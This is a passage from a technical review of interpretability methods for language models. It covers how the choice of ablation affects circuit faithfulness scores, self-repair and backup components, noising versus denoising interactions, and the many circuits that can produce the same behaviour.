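Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing an activation can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the original activation carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the model respond as if to another prompt or contradicts the signals from other components. The measured effect of removing a component can therefore depend on the replacement. Suppose a model is always certain of one of two answers, and all its information about which is right passes through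 a single component. If a replacement only deletes this information, we would expect the model to give each answer a probability of 50%, a KL divergence of about 0.69 nats from its original output. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the opposite answer, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

### What each replacement leaves in place

| Replacement | Information that remains | What the test asks |
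|---|---|---|
| Zero | None from the component | Can the circuit produce the behaviour from scratch? |
| Mean over the task's prompts | What those prompts have in common | Can the circuit handle what varies between the prompts? |
| Value from another prompt | What the two prompts share, plus details of the other prompt | Can the circuit give the right answer despite signals from another prompt? |
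| Fitted constant | Nothing about the current prompt, but possibly something about the task | How well could the model do without the component's information? |

Each replacement can also take the network outside its normal range. If a neuron's value lies between 8 and 12 on all text, training has fitted the later components to that range, and zero is far outside it. A mean can be just as unusual. If a component outputs −5 on half the prompts and 5 on the other half, its mean is 0, which no prompt produces.

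Resampling replaces a component's output with one it produces on another prompt, but that value may not fit the values around it. Li and Janson found that resampling does relatively little damage on Greater-Than, where all the sentences follow one template and differ only in a noun and the years. It does much more damage on IOI, where two random prompts can have unrelated words at almost every position.

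Matched corrupted prompts reduce this problem because they share nearly all their words with the clean prompt. For the same reason, they can retain information from the clean prompt that helps with the task. Some behaviours also have no corrupted prompt that lines up word for word with the clean one. To study negation, one might compare "Paris is a city" with "Paris is not a city", but the extra word moves every later word by one position, so patching by position inserts the activation for the wrong word.

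Li and Janson point out that almost any replacement creates a combination of activations that no text would produce, because one can usually work out a neuron's value from the other neurons in its layer. They think an unusual combination matters only if later components respond to it differently.

### Noise or another prompt

The choice of replacement also affects which components researchers find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring clean activations. One adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

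On 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found it. When they replaced words instead, the peak was hardly visible. They also varied the number of layers restored, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing words gave the sharper result, so Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the effect.

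Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces another valid IOI sentence, in which "John" is the right answer, and the name movers attend to "John" in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the name movers gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise. Noise therefore seems to disrupt the name movers as well as remove the information about which name occurs twice. They call this evidence tentative.

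The choice of score also affects which heads are detected. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" lowers the average probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most another 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a drop of at least 0.027. They missed the negative name mover 11.10 because it caused a drop of only 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they missed both negative name movers. They still detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

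The results also depend on which words one corrupts. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, but corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every combination of method and score. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise where possible, measuring logit difference rather than probability, and trying several choices of words to corrupt.

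### How far the scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the same problem for whole circuits. They list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to start from the clean or the corrupted run, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

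Their main case is the IOI circuit. They started from Wang and colleagues' test, which used mean ablation of whole heads, took token positions into account and gave a score of 87%. This score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's, without subtracting the score of an empty circuit. They then changed one part of the test at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
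|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Insert values from single prompts instead of means | Falls, though not significantly when ablating edges |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit | Falls |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Rises |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the other order |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Rises |

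The figure of nearly 150% comes from *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong. The post explains that ablating only whole heads leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those that Wang and colleagues had left out, such as the connections from the previous-token heads to the name movers. The 87% therefore describes a larger circuit than the one in their diagram. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that leaving extra edges intact can also raise a circuit's accuracy, by up to 85 percentage points.

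The post also reports that taking means over only about four prompts reproduced the 87%. It suggests that an average over so few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong names, whereas an average over more prompts only removes information.

Scores also varied widely between prompts even when the test stayed the same. Some reached tens of thousands of percent, and few were close to 100%. Miller and colleagues wrote that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

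The docstring circuit's score was similarly unstable. Its discoverers had ablated whole heads, ignoring token positions, and reported that the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues took the circuit's token positions into account, its score dropped sharply, whereas the IOI circuit's score had risen. The docstring circuit therefore probably depends on computation at positions its discoverers had left out.

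A third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every activation in the model is replaced by its mean, the model picks the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model is never right, because those activations favour the other sport. The circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model was replaced with such activations, but did far better with means. This doesn't refute the original researchers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit.

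### When the ablation changes the right answer

Miller and colleagues then asked whether these differences matter when we know how the network works. They used the two tiny transformers compiled by Tracr. ACDC had recovered the circuits in both perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs. One of the transformers outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses only one attention head, which reads the position of each character directly from the input.

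This positional information is the same for every string of a given length. If we replace the value on the edge from the input to the head with its value on another string, nothing changes, so by this test the circuit doesn't need the edge. If we use zeros instead, the head loses the positions and the output is wrong, so the circuit does need it. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but searched for it with values from other inputs.

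When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the search, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. Two other methods also did so after the team adapted them to score edges instead of whole components. The low scores had come from a mismatch between two definitions, not from a failure of the algorithm. The same mismatch can affect any comparison with a hand-found circuit if the people who found it used a different ablation from the search.

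### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a single standard. They ask how well the model could have done without a component's information, and replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average KL divergence between the model's output and its output with the activation set to a

No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The result can differ considerably from the mean. Suppose a component outputs 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and a later component switches on whenever this value exceeds 0.5. The mean is 1, so mean ablation switches the later component on for every prompt, which is wrong for nine prompts in ten. A constant of 0 keeps it off and is wrong for only one in ten. The mean is the best constant if the rest of the network is linear and the damage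 is measured by squared distance, but neither condition holds for a transformer's probabilities.

Li and Janson justify this standard by noting that zero and mean ablation each insert a constant, while resampling inserts a different one on each run. The average damage from resampling is an average over those constants, so it can't be smaller than the damage from the best constant. All these methods remove all of the component's information about the current prompt, so deletion can't explain why one does more damage than another. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing. The proof doesn't cover corrupted prompts, because their activations depend on the clean prompt.

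Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as corrupted prompts. By their reasoning, most of the damage usually measured with zero, resampling and mean ablation comes from spoofing.

For whole circuits, they fitted the constants and chose the edges together, with one constant per component. Their best IOI circuits with 1,000 edges had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best circuits under corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

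The choice of ablation also changed how good the hand-found circuits looked. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found IOI circuit's, while with the other methods, optimised circuits with fewer edges had divergences 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because people chose the hand-found circuit with a detailed understanding of the model. But Shi and colleagues had found that about a fifth of the hand-found circuit's edges were unnecessary, so it isn't a reliable standard for judging an ablation method.

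The main objection is that fitted constants can help the circuit. They carry information about the task, though none about the current prompt, such as whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". In GPT-2 small they comprise about 19,000 numbers, and training could set these to values that activate a route the full model doesn't normally use. The circuit would then match the model's output by a different mechanism.

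Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model that kept many unused mechanisms would waste its capacity. However, GPT-2 small does contain spare mechanisms, such as the backup name movers. Learned masks have a related problem. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* notes that, in earlier work on vision tasks, similar masks achieved good performance even in networks with random weights. With both masks and constants, a good score may come from the fitting rather than from the model.

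### Scores above 1

A circuit can score higher than the full model if it omits components that lower the score. Suppose the name movers raise the logit difference by 5, the negative name movers lower it by 2, and the corrupted score is 0. The full model then scores 3, while a circuit with the name movers but not the negative ones scores 5, so its faithfulness is 5/3, or about 1.67. If we also remove a name mover that contributes 2, the circuit is missing more of the model, but its faithfulness is exactly 1 because the two omissions cancel out and its score falls to 3.

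*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit of sparse features in Pythia-70M, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. In Gemma, a larger model, the circuits for the same two tasks had faithfulness of 0.07 and 0.23. As the threshold for including features fell, faithfulness slowly approached 1, though not steadily.

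Li and Janson explain that a model can keep components that lower its score on one task because training rewards performance on all text, and those components can improve results elsewhere. They therefore compare the circuit's output with the model's own output rather than the correct answer, so that a circuit can't score better by leaving such components out.

### One standard or several

Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. They argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once one specifies how to isolate and score it. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that context, so it tests only the choice between the names. They do consider it clearly right to ablate edges when a circuit is described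 as a set of edges, and to test specific token positions when the circuit specifies them.

Li and Janson instead argue that optimal ablation is the only answer to their question of how well a model can perform at best without a given component. Their proof supports this, but only for that question. The constant that replaces the component's output also depends on the prompts and the measure of damage, so researchers still have to state both when they report a score under optimal ablation.

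In the comments on *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a reader argued that a sufficiently clear question always has a correct ablation, and the post's author agreed. The reader also suggested that mean ablation and resampling are low-compute approximations to a better method, which is to run the circuit with activations from each corrupted prompt in turn and average the outputs. Mean ablation averages the activations first, which gives a different result in a non-linear network, and resampling from a single prompt biases the output towards that prompt's answer.

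The fixed corrupted prompts in MIB make scores comparable, but only for that one ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that combines thirteen search methods with six tests of the resulting circuit. CircuitKIT reports the test results side by side instead of as a single number, together with matched baselines, because a different ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods and existing code usually has one ablation built in. The tests can show that a circuit does well under one ablation and badly under another, but researchers still have to decide which ablation fits their question.

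## 2022–2026: Backup components and interaction effects

The damage from removing a component also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. Wang and colleagues simultaneously removed the IOI circuit's three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model to find which heads now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest ones "backup name movers".

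Four of these eight heads behave much like the name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses, which here means the second "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, so that the model has to work without them.

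### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. To get a layer's direct effect, they converted its output straight into logits and measured how much it added to the logit of the model's top answer. To get its full effect, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts, 15 for each test, and measured how much the top answer's logit fell.

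On most prompts and in most layers, the full effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm later layers that rely on it. In two examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, removing an attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though they note that the model is still weaker on average after the removal. Dropout can't be the only cause, because this model was trained without it.

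Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair for a head as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

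"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured how much later components compensate when an attention head is ablated. The experiments used Pythia-1B and a million tokens of its training data, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Later components partly compensated for the loss of many heads, and the same was true for heads in the later layers of several other model families. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved without the head.

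Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP block comes after them. The cause is the model's final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

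If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output from other text reduced the scaling factor on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them. The amount of self-repair therefore depends partly on the kind of ablation.

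Rushing and Nanda suggest that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

### Causes that patching misses

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that patching one component at a time can miss causes, a problem philosophers know from work on causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. This is called overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had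 not. Mueller considers the backup name movers and the Hydra effect to be examples of preemption.

He writes that in a case of preemption, ablation finds the main component but reveals the backup only once the main component is gone. Ablation finds the main component only if the backup is imperfect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If Billy never misses, the bottle breaks even without Suzy's rock, so removing one throw at a time detects neither.

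Components can also be redundant only on a particular dataset. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, the two neurons may look interchangeable. If either one is enough to bring the later component close to its maximum, removing the other has little effect. More varied prompts would show that the two neurons do different things.

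A circuit can also leave out a component because causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can miss such intermediate steps. In Mueller's example from Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that led into it. When he searched again with this feature's activation as the score, he found features for particular numbers, then for number sequences, then for increasing sequences.

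Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each still has a measurable share. He recommends patching in both directions and keeping a component if either one has an effect.

### Noising, denoising and two gates

Logic gates show why one direction can miss what the other finds. Suppose a component's output a and the rest of the network's output b both feed into a gate. Both are 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean input. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, while an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. The last column gives the results for simple addition.

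| | OR | AND | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising a (b stays at 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Denoising a (b stays at 0) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Interaction effect | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues put the same relation the other way round:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction effect

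They argue that transformers are prone to such interactions because the residual stream always carries information around the patched component. Later layers combine this information with the patched signal non-linearly.

They also prove that the interaction effect depends on how far the patched component and everything that bypasses it each move between the two inputs, and on how sharply the later part of the network curves. For example, let y = a · b, where a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5 between the corrupted and the clean input. Noising a lowers y by 3 · 5 − 1 · 5 = 10, and denoising it raises y by 3 · 2 − 1 · 2 = 4. The interaction effect is the difference, 6, which equals the change in a times the change in b.

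Interaction should be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly the same. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by noising effect and by denoising effect, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted input | Model | Rank correlation |
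|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Noun changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Profession replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | Different start year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Different start year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

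The choice of direction hardly matters on the agreement task, but on IOI in GPT-2 medium the two directions produce almost unrelated lists of important heads. The small changes between prompts also explain why Vig and colleagues saw little interaction among attention heads when they replaced only "she" with "he".

Interaction is rare in the small transformers that researchers compile with Tracr. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found none for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add up. ACDC and the hypothesis tests had good results on compiled models, but these results are less reassuring because compiled models contain little of the interaction that makes trained models difficult.

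### The IOI heads under both directions

In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the denoising and noising effects of every head on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version. Name mover 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575. Its interaction effect is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. A researcher who ranked heads by noising would therefore probably miss some of the heads that can supply the answer.

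Denoising misses different heads from noising. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on the name's position. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them there. Their signal is useful only if other heads act on it, and a corrupted prompt with three different names has no repetition to detect. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, noising also leaves the four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names.

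Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the backup name movers don't all respond the same way when the main name movers are removed. For three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the noising effect stays about the same. Head 10.2 does take over, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). These figures include both direct and indirect effects on the output, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads by their direct effect alone.

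The sign of the interaction effect only partly indicates a head's role. The duplicate-token heads and the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary", both have positive interaction effects. But when S-inhibition head 8.6 is removed, the duplicate-token heads become less useful, while the negative name movers lower the logit only about half as much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had to remove heads in pairs to distinguish these cases. They recommend reporting interaction effects as information about the model rather than trying to eliminate them.

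### Sets of components

Circuit tests remove many components at once, which adds interactions among the removed components themselves. For two components A and B:

effect of noising A and B = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + cross-interaction

If A and B are the two inputs of an OR gate, noising either one alone has no effect, but noising both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The single effects sum to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. For an AND gate, each single effect is 1, so they sum to 2, but the joint effect is still 1 and the cross-interaction is −1. With more than two components, every pair, every group of three and so on has its own interaction term.

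This matters for reproduction because running a circuit on its own means noising everything outside it. Noising all the outside components together can have a large effect even if noising each one alone has almost none. If we rank edges by their noising effects, both inputs of an OR gate end up at the bottom, and a circuit made of the top-ranked edges contains neither. The gate then outputs 0 when the full model would output 1. ACDC would keep one of the two inputs, as it did in the toy transformer with two interchangeable heads.

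Shi and colleagues had found that removing the edges of the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same with attention heads. The logit difference fell by 4.75 when they replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, but by only 3.68 when they did this for all 144 heads in the model. Replacing all 144 did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

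The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, so they then push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −1.44 − 1.08 = −2.52. A score for the outside heads is therefore meaningful only if one also states whether the circuit was present when it was measured.

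### Searching in both directions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain which edges a search method can find by treating the edges into a component as inputs to AND, OR or ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution. Noising finds AND and ADDER edges, while denoising finds OR and ADDER edges. They therefore run both searches and classify edges found only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as ADDER.

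They test completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues did, by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how much damage this does. Suppose components A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the outputs of the two gates are added together. The smallest circuit that reproduces the full output needs A1, A2 and either A3 or A4. The smallest set whose removal destroys the output is A3, A4 and either A1 or A2. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour will therefore tend to leave out backups, such as the second input to the OR gate.

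Chen and colleagues added the denoising direction to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning and tested them on GPT-2 small with IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size. The gap was widest for EAP, which finds neither input of an OR gate with noising alone. The combined circuits, run on their own, reproduced the model about as well as noising circuits and better than denoising circuits. Repeated searches also gave more similar results, since a method that needs only one input of an OR gate may find a different one each time.

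Chen and colleagues matched the ACDC edges on IOI to the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues described. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

However, the labels depend on the comparison between the two searches. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit, and the method mislabels them as AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits about the same number of edges. They also acknowledge that there may be other gates, such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. When both inputs change from 0 to 1, the XOR output stays 0, but patching just one input in either direction changes it to 1. Both searches could therefore keep the edge, and the method would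 label it an ADDER edge.

### How much the intact model depends on a circuit

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to prevent backups from taking over during the measurement. When they noise a set of components, they hold some later components, which they call witnesses, at their clean-run values. In the preemption example, this amounts to holding fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw has an effect again.

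Under ordinary noising, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. With witnesses, which are components held at their clean-run values, the order reversed: the backups scored 0.60 and the main name movers 1.16. Using witnesses solves the problem only for backups that are inactive in the clean run. If two rocks both hit a bottle, removing one while holding the other to what it actually did still leaves the bottle broken. Detecting overdetermination requires removing both components together.

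*Slaying the Hydra* therefore also searches over sets of attention heads, using a method called JuntaLearner. The method gives each head a trainable number that determines how likely the head is to enter a randomly drawn set. It noises the heads in the set, measures the drop in the task score, and adjusts the numbers so that sets whose removal does more damage are drawn more often. The sets start large and shrink during training. Large sets reveal effects that require several heads, and smaller ones help to show which heads matter.

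The paper also introduces a score called kill, which measures how much the intact model depends on a circuit:

kill = (score of intact model − score with circuit noised) / (score of intact model − score with all candidates noised)

The candidates here are all the attention heads, so a kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every attention head. By the figures in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the 26-head IOI circuit has a kill of 4.75/3.68 ≈ 1.29, which means the model depends heavily on these heads. In the same setting, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 ≈ 0.61, so its heads alone recover only about three-fifths of the behaviour.

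A high kill score can also come from heads that all tasks depend on. A second score, called net, therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* tests these scores on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It averages each score over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight than they have in CPR and CMD. It also gives no credit for values above 1. The baselines in the table rank heads by signed score, with the most helpful first.

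| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats exact noising of single heads, the method whose weaknesses motivated it. Its lead is larger when the best settings are chosen separately for each task and score, an advantage the other methods didn't have. JuntaLearner was faster than exact noising on the largest model but slower on the two smaller ones. On the largest model's slowest task, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact noising took 97.

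Training on shrinking sets improved all three scores (net, kill and faithfulness) over training on single heads. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed as witnesses was less useful. It made all three scores worse on GPT-2 small and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. So this technique, which corrects the order of the name movers, doesn't generally produce better circuits.

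The ranking of methods also depends on which score is used. On Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, because it tended to choose the same heads for different tasks. Matryoshka Attribution, which trains by noising everything outside the circuit, did better on faithfulness than on kill. JuntaLearner noises the circuit itself, and kill measures the effect of that noising.

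### Repair or release

All these responses assume that components react to a removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes this, arguing that what looks like repair is usually the end of an opposition that existed before the removal.

To illustrate their argument, suppose a later neuron reads the output of the head that adds 0.5 to a logit, and always subtracts 60% of that output from the logit. In the intact model, the head contributes 0.5 and the neuron −0.3, for a total of 0.2. If we remove the head, both contributions disappear and the logit falls by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 0.3, although no component has taken over the head's function. Noising and denoising also give the same effect in this linear example, so self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's definition can occur without an interaction effect.

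Ahmad and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by asking four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the difference in the answer. The researchers changed the activation of these core neurons step by step and measured the contributions of selected later neurons and other directions at each step.

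They express each step as a dose. At +1 the core neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its value from the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. Over this range, they found that a later component's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope · dose

Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights, because they move against the core neurons, and those with a positive slope relays. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the correct answer's score by 2.1 in the intact model, but raised it by 3.9 under the strongest intervention. Lines fitted on three doses predicted the contributions at the doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the response range.

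This could also explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a statement and 2 on its partner. The midpoint is 4, and setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2. If the two activations are 6 and 5, the midpoint is 5.5, and setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −11. Mean ablation and resampling also give doses that vary between prompts and that researchers don't control.

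A straight line is good evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the main component fails and then switches on. But a component can follow a straight line without opposing the main component in the intact model. For example, with a constant of 0.2 and a slope of −0.2, it contributes nothing at the normal dose, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.4 after a full swap. An ordinary ablation couldn't distinguish this counterweight from a backup.

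The tests cover one task, measured at one token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They found that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the response, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggested. The two figures may not be comparable, because removing a head shortens the residual stream, while swapping in a partner's activation does not necessarily do so. They repeated the test on the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

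The two readings imply different circuits. A backup component that does nothing until another component breaks plays no part in how the intact model produces its answer, so the circuit can leave it out. But a component that cancels part of the signal on every prompt does play a part, and it belongs in the circuit even if the circuit scores higher without it.

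## 2025–2026: Many different circuits with the same behaviour

Backups are one reason a network can contain several circuits that each produce the same answers. To find out how many there are, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. They looked for circuits with zero error.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, with 18 connections in total. They trained it to compute XOR, then ran every circuit on its own, deleting the rest of the network instead of replacing it with values from another input. They found 85 circuits with zero error.

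A circuit specifies where a computation happens but not what it is, so Méloux and colleagues also searched for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A neuron's activation is continuous, so this requires choosing a threshold and treating values below it as 0 and values above it as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.3 the neuron is an OR gate, and with 0.7 it is an AND gate. Each choice affects the possible interpretations of the next layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

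An explanation here is a circuit together with one reading of it. The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. These medians are lower bounds, because there were too many circuits to test them all, and Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

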